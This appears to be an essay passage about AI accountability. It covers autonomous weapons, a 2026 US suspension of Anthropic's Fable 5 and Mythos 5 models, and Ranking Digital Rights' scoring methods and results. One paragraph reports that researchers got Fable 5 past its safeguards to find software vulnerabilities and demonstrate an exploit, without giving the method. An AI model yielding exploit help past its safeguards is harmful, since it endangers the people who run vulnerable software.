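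They reject a "human in the loop" as a remedy for now. The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026), in a statement to UN talks in Geneva the same month, also warned that time pressure and automation bias undermine oversight that exists only in name, but it wants "meaningful human control" to be the standard for any use of force. The two positions differ less than they appear to, because a standard that no current system can meet amounts to a ban.

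The signatories of the joint statement say that opacity makes it hard to assign responsibility, but they also want criminal responsibility for those who deploy AI systems that contribute to international crimes. These positions are in some tension, but they fit together if the blame attaches to the decision to deploy, which is usually much easier to trace than the decision to strike. The signatories treat suppliers similarly. A company may have little say over its product once it signs a military contract, so it should refuse the contract if it can't prevent abuse.

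This is one answer to the problem MacKinnon left open, of people who are responsible for a network they don't control. They can be responsible for having given up control. But criminal courts usually require proof of intent or knowledge, so a commander who studied the system's error rate might be easier to convict than one who never asked about it.

### Eighteen days without access

MacKinnon also wonders whether companies or governments will decide who may connect to the new networks. In June 2026 a company and a government both made such decisions about the same AI model.

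Anthropic released two versions of the model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters against dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used national-security export controls to restrict both, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from access, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

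The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in finding this, but it named the models, so others can check. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order came without specific reasons or a transparent process set out in law.

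On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension began (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two sides had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. AI researchers usually use that word in a different sense.

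Before the government intervened, Anthropic had already restricted access to its models by deciding who could have Mythos 5, what Fable 5 would refuse and how much of it a subscription would buy. The government added nationality as a condition. A customer in Nairobi who lost access knew who had caused this and who was responsible for it, but had no way to make the Commerce Department explain itself. Identifying who was responsible had been the easy part for Ilori too.

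An open system would have protected that customer, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, even if it turns out to be dangerous. Some governments now want that protection despite the risk. Hendrix (2026) reports in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called at the United Nations in September for a "coalition of the independents" to build a shared open-source model. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, warned of the digital divide becoming an "artificial intelligence divide", a concern close to the question MacKinnon asked in 2015.

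### Which states lose power

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave a gloomy answer at the same meeting to MacKinnon's question of whether nation states will lose or gain power. He warned that power was moving from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals" on an extraordinary scale, as Louis (2026) reports in *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines*. In an earlier speech, which Dawn covered in *Global problems will not be solved by one power ‘calling the shots’*, he had stressed that the power was not passing to "people".

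Guterres is close to MacKinnon on the source of the danger. *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) reports his argument that the central threat is a lack of accountability and oversight rather than the technology itself. But he also spoke of AI agents "going rogue", so he still worries about the machines too.

The June suspension suggests that Guterres's warning may hold for most governments but not for the American one. One US government department took away a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people, and the company complied within hours although it disagreed. Only a government with legal authority over Anthropic could do that, so France and Bangladesh could not have issued or lifted the order.

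Even the American government relied heavily on companies. Amazon's researchers found the weakness, Anthropic built the repair, and much of what officials will learn about the next model depends on commitments that Anthropic offered. Officials could switch the model off alone, but they needed help to judge whether they should. President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. His government can already give orders to the leading companies, so it has little reason to share that power with governments that lack it.

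## Ranking Digital Rights and the measurement of company accountability

MacKinnon worried about the combined power of governments and companies years before she wrote "Electric Brains". In *Consent of the Networked* (2012), she argued that the corporations and governments that "build, operate, and govern cyberspace" are not accountable enough for their power over its users. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on their social impact, quotes this argument and calls the book the "source code" of Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), which MacKinnon founded in 2013.

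Much of the book's argument came from China. David Greene interviewed MacKinnon for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which published the conversation under Jillian York's name. She recalls that when the commercial internet arrived in China in 1995, journalists, policymakers and companies all assumed the Communist Party couldn't survive it, and says "we were all a bit naive". By the later 2000s she was studying Chinese bloggers and watching the government use private platforms for censorship and surveillance. Only one chapter of the book is about China, though. Her larger warning was that Western democracies would move in the same direction if they carried on as they were.

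At RDR, MacKinnon and her colleagues broke that warning into questions narrow enough for a researcher to check the answers. The warning alone doesn't specify what any particular company should change.

### From rights to percentages

RDR takes its standards from international human rights documents. MacKinnon tells Greene that under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, governments have a duty to protect people's rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and everybody has to provide a remedy when something goes wrong. RDR concentrates on freedom of expression and privacy because, according to its *2020 RDR Index methodology*, people who lack these two rights can't use technology to defend their other rights. In 2020 RDR added freedom of information and freedom from discrimination. Its ranking, the RDR Index, then covered censorship, surveillance and data-driven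 discrimination, three of the four violations MacKinnon had listed in her essay.

Biddle and Zhang, who wrote up RDR's 2020 findings on algorithms, prefer human rights to the ethics pledges that many technology companies publish, because nobody can enforce a pledge. This contrast is a little too strong, since human rights treaties bind states rather than companies, and the Guiding Principles don't bind companies either. But they give researchers a fixed standard that the companies didn't write.

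RDR sorts its questions into governance, freedom of expression and information, and privacy. Each category contains several indicators, and each indicator is a list of smaller questions called elements. Researchers look for the answers in documents that the company has made public and give full, partial or no credit for each element. Here is an invented indicator on how a site ranks its users' posts, with 100 points for full credit and 50 for partial credit:

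| Element | What the company has published | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Does it disclose whether software ranks posts? | A help page confirms that it does. | 100 |
| Does it explain which factors affect the ranking? | The page names two factors "among others". | 50 |
| Does it tell users how to turn the ranking off? | Nothing | 0 |
| Does it tell users whether their data trains the software? | Nothing | 0 |

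The indicator score is the average, (100 + 50 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 37.5%, and the company's total is the average of its indicator scores. If the company then adds an off switch and explains it clearly, the indicator score rises to 62.5%. If all 58 indicators of the 2020 edition apply to the company, its total rises by 25/58, or about 0.4 percentage points.

An equally large improvement on any other indicator, such as one on data breaches, would raise a company's total score by the same amount, so a company can make up for silence on a dangerous subject by being open about a safer one. This seems to have happened in 2020 with Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive summary* of that year's edition, Baidu was the third-most improved platform but still disclosed nothing about the government's censorship and surveillance requirements.

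RDR takes care over the individual answers. For the 2020 edition, it used 32 outside researchers from 17 countries and showed each company its preliminary results. A company could get a score changed only by pointing to a public document, not by giving private assurances. This keeps flattering but undocumented claims out of the ranking, but it also means that a company with good unpublished rules gets the same zero as a company with none.

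### The first editions

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) ranked 16 internet and telecommunications companies in November 2015. *Ranking—and Improving—Digital Rights* (2016), by an RDR analyst at New America, the think tank that then housed the project, gives the results. Google came first with 65%, and Vodafone led the telecommunications companies with 54%. Only six companies reached 50%, and nearly half scored below 25%. MacKinnon said at the launch that 65% would be a D in school, but she called the index "a diagnostic test", the kind students take at the start of a class to find out where they stand.

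Some companies then improved their disclosures. Facebook had lost points because its report on government requests didn't make clear which services the report covered, and the company soon added that detail. In 2015 no company published figures on how often it enforced its own rules against users, but by 2020 Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) found that seven published at least some. It is harder to know how much of this the ranking caused. RDR attributes some of Alibaba's openness about personal data to tighter Chinese regulation, and scandals and new laws were also pushing companies elsewhere to disclose more. The Facebook correction is more convincing evidence of the ranking's influence because it fixed such a specific fault.

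The 2020 edition covered 26 companies, 14 of them digital platforms, and was the first with indicators on "algorithmic systems". RDR uses this term for software that automates, optimizes or personalizes the use of a platform, which includes much of what "Electric Brains" is about. Biddle and Zhang report that none of the 14 platforms had published a commitment to respect human rights in developing and using such systems. However, six belonged to the Partnership on AI, an association that promotes responsible AI, and four had published AI principles. Two telecommunications companies, Telefónica and Vodafone, had made the human rights commitment. Only Alibaba, Apple and Baidu told users that their data helped to develop or train algorithms.

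These new questions lowered many companies' scores by about five points, so it is risky to compare totals across the years. On the questions that stayed the same, every company except Google and AT&T did better in 2020 than in 2019, but most totals went down because RDR had raised the standard.

Biddle and Zhang also conclude from the lack of public explanation that companies don't have oversight of their own systems. This doesn't follow, because a company may keep quiet about a system precisely because it understands it well, and they concede in the same passage that companies may have strong rules they don't publish. Reporters exposed Facebook's confusion over its own group recommendations, which is much better evidence of missing oversight than the lack of a public explanation.

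MacKinnon was no longer director when these results came out. New America (2020) announced on 2 September 2020 that her deputy, Jessica Dheere, would succeed her, while MacKinnon stayed on as founding director into 2021. RDR had drafted and tested the algorithm indicators while MacKinnon was director, and her successors produced the later editions.

### Who pays for the amplification

In 2020 RDR also published two reports on social media's business model. The Benton Institute's *It's Not Just the Content, It's the Business Model* summarizes the first, which connects online harm to companies that earn money by collecting people's data and selling advertisers the chance to reach them. RDR asked these companies to explain what their content-shaping algorithms are for and which variables influence them. It also wanted the companies to disclose who can pay to influence users, and to let users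 decide whether algorithms shape what they see.

MacKinnon puts the argument more bluntly to Greene, saying that most of the harm comes from how the company targets, amplifies and monetizes bad content, rather than from the fact that "something bad appears on Facebook". This differs from the amplification claim in "Electric Brains" because the company now has a financial reason to magnify some of what is in people more than the rest.

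Biddle and Zhang cite a 2016 study of users in Germany by Facebook's own researchers. It found that 64% of the time, when somebody joined an extremist group, it was because the platform had recommended it. Some of these people would no doubt have found such a group anyway, but explaining their membership only by their extremism leaves out Facebook's recommendation.

Housing advertisements fit both versions. Reporters at ProPublica showed that Facebook let advertisers choose "ethnic affinity groups" to include or exclude, although American law forbids landlords to discriminate by race. The prejudice comes from the landlord, as the essay would suggest. But the tool keeps the excluded people from ever seeing the advertisement, whereas without it the landlord would have to turn them away one at a time, and they might notice. Civil rights groups sued, and Facebook commissioned an audit. The auditors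 complained that they did not get full access to the details of the company's programs.

The business model can't explain everything. Some of the best counterexamples come from Wikipedia, which is run by MacKinnon's next employer and doesn't sell advertising. She tells Greene that well-funded states promote false stories there and that volunteers in Belarus went to jail for correcting them. Censors' motives are often political rather than commercial. The business model may cause "most of the harm" at Facebook, but that explanation wouldn't fit the Chinese internet that first made her suspicious.

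She has also moved away from the "Neither" in the essay's "Both. Neither." If it meant that technology is neutral, she now rejects that idea, at least for platforms. She tells Greene that a platform that claims to treat everybody the same ignores differences in power between its users, and so perpetuates and probably amplifies injustice. She compares it to a public housing office that doesn't consider its tenants' circumstances.

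### X falls and Meta explains itself

RDR moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance in January 2024 and published its next ranking of platforms in April 2025. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) scored 14 companies on more than 300 aspects of their policies. Most total scores had improved since 2022, but no company scored above 50%. The three Chinese companies that RDR had assessed before improved the most, having started with low scores.

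X had the largest fall in the history of the index. In 2020, when it was still Twitter, it had come first among the platforms. That ranking was accurate, but it did not protect users from changes under a new owner. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) connects the decline with the company's move from public to private ownership under Elon Musk and the loss of its human rights team. X published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023 and removed many of the old ones. It published one in September 2024, too late for RDR to count, so the new ranking may slightly understate how much X was disclosing by the time the ranking appeared. RDR also notes that the company complied with a larger share of government demands after Musk bought it.

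Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, now discloses more about how its algorithms recommend and rank posts. In January 2025, however, it announced the end of its fact-checking program, starting in the United States, and changed its rules in a way that Ranking Digital Rights says allows dehumanizing language. A company's disclosure can improve while its rules get worse, because it can explain a bad rule as clearly as a good one.

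In 2026 RDR evaluated 12 telecommunications companies. Telefónica came first with 57%, and for the first time all 12 disclosed that they carry out some kind of impact or risk assessment of how their products and policies may affect human rights. Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026) reports that nearly all had published human rights commitments on AI or at least basic AI principles. But only a few gave concrete information about who oversees their AI internally, how they develop it or whether customers can keep their data out of it.

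In 2020, only Telefónica and Vodafone had a human rights commitment on algorithms. Part of the large apparent improvement since then comes from including general AI principles in the 2026 count, the kind of document Biddle and Zhang had dismissed. The number of assessments is also a poor guide to their quality. The World Benchmarking Alliance applied its own stricter criteria to technology companies' AI assessments and found that only one came close to passing, a study Microsoft had commissioned of technologies it licenses to law enforcement agencies.

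### Disclosure and conduct

The main weakness of the index is that it scores what companies disclose, not the conduct that harms people. In the invented example above, the company would earn its extra points by describing the off switch, and RDR's researchers wouldn't check whether the switch works. Yandex, the Russian search company, shows how much disclosure and conduct can differ. It was one of only three search engines in the 2020 ranking that published an outline of how they order results. In April of that year, Russians searching for the opposition politician Alexei Navalny suddenly got overwhelmingly negative results. Yandex blamed an experimental feature, but only after a public outcry. Nobody could have predicted the episode from the published outline.

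RDR doesn't claim otherwise. The analyst writing for New America in 2016 called the index "one step" toward accountability, a modest claim that is defensible because outsiders can test published promises. The Markup could embarrass Facebook over its group recommendations because Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that the company had stopped making them.

But somebody still has to do the testing, and companies can make that difficult. Researchers at New York University ran a project called Ad Observatory, which collected data on how advertisers target people on Facebook. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook ordered the project's leaders to stop, citing its terms of service.

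Consequences are even scarcer, since Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) can't fine anyone and relies on bad publicity and investors. In 2025 RDR pointed out that executives and insiders at some of the largest companies can veto what other shareholders ask for. Privately held companies such as X have no public shareholders to rally. The index therefore helps people get explanations from companies, but does much less to bring about the consequences that accountability also requires.

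A company may also not be to blame for its low score. MacKinnon tells Greene that a well-meaning company may face a government that will jail its employees if they refuse an order and that treats the order itself as a state secret. RDR would find little public information and give the company a low score, though the government made the choice. MacKinnon, who spent eight years ranking companies, concedes that some of the rhetoric about corporate accountability has "gone a little overboard" in overlooking this.

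### The missing AI companies

RDR's coverage of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, is patchy. The 2025 edition included several companies that develop such models, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, and services such as the assistants Alexa and Siri. Its 14 companies did not include Anthropic or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so readers couldn't use the index to compare OpenAI with Google on users' rights.

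*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), fills part of the gap by scoring 13 developers on 100 indicators. CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Seven companies, including OpenAI, supplied reports on their own models, and the Stanford team wrote the reports on the other six, including Anthropic. Like RDR's ranking, the index measures transparency, so it has the same main weakness.

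In April 2026 Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) left the World Benchmarking Alliance and became an independent initiative. Its announcement, *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, introduces a new program on the "transparency, power, and partnerships" of companies that supply generative AI, but doesn't name the companies. Examining partnerships is sensible, because a telecommunications company that builds another firm's model into its service may know little about how the model works. RDR also plans quick investigations that go beyond privacy and free expression. It says it will talk to companies but won't help them with "transparency washing", presumably meaning disclosure that makes a company look accountable without making it so. The announcement also echoes the last paragraph of "Electric Brains". RDR writes that new AI systems have widened an "accountability vacuum" that "good intentions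 alone" can't fill.

### MacKinnon after RDR

The Wikimedia Foundation, where MacKinnon worked from 2021 to 2025, has published a human rights impact assessment of how AI and machine learning interact with its projects. It introduced the assessment in *Making sure AI serves people and knowledge stays human*. RDR had long asked companies for this kind of study. It is unclear whether MacKinnon contributed to it.

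MacKinnon's own public remarks from those years are mostly about platforms and the laws that govern them. She touches on AI when she discusses deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) with Greene. She opposes laws that would simply make platforms remove deepfakes and other false content, because software and moderators miss satire and context, and because people need to show a fake to expose it.

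She also describes a test she put to lawmakers, asking how a law would "stand up to a bad election". A power to remove falsehoods may look safe under the present government and be dangerous under the next. She had child protection and disinformation in mind, but the test applies equally well to the export controls the US government used against Anthropic's models in June 2026. A government that respected the courts and the press could use such controls to keep a dangerous model from spies, but a worse one could use them to punish a company for its politics. If the government didn't have to give its reasons, outsiders would struggle to tell which purpose the controls served.

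At the start of 2026 MacKinnon returned to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she had been a fellow two decades earlier. She is also one of the first four Community Advisors to Ranking Digital Rights. The organization says the advisors help develop its governance and principles, so its current executive director, Jan Rydzak, and his colleagues will be responsible for the research on generative AI.
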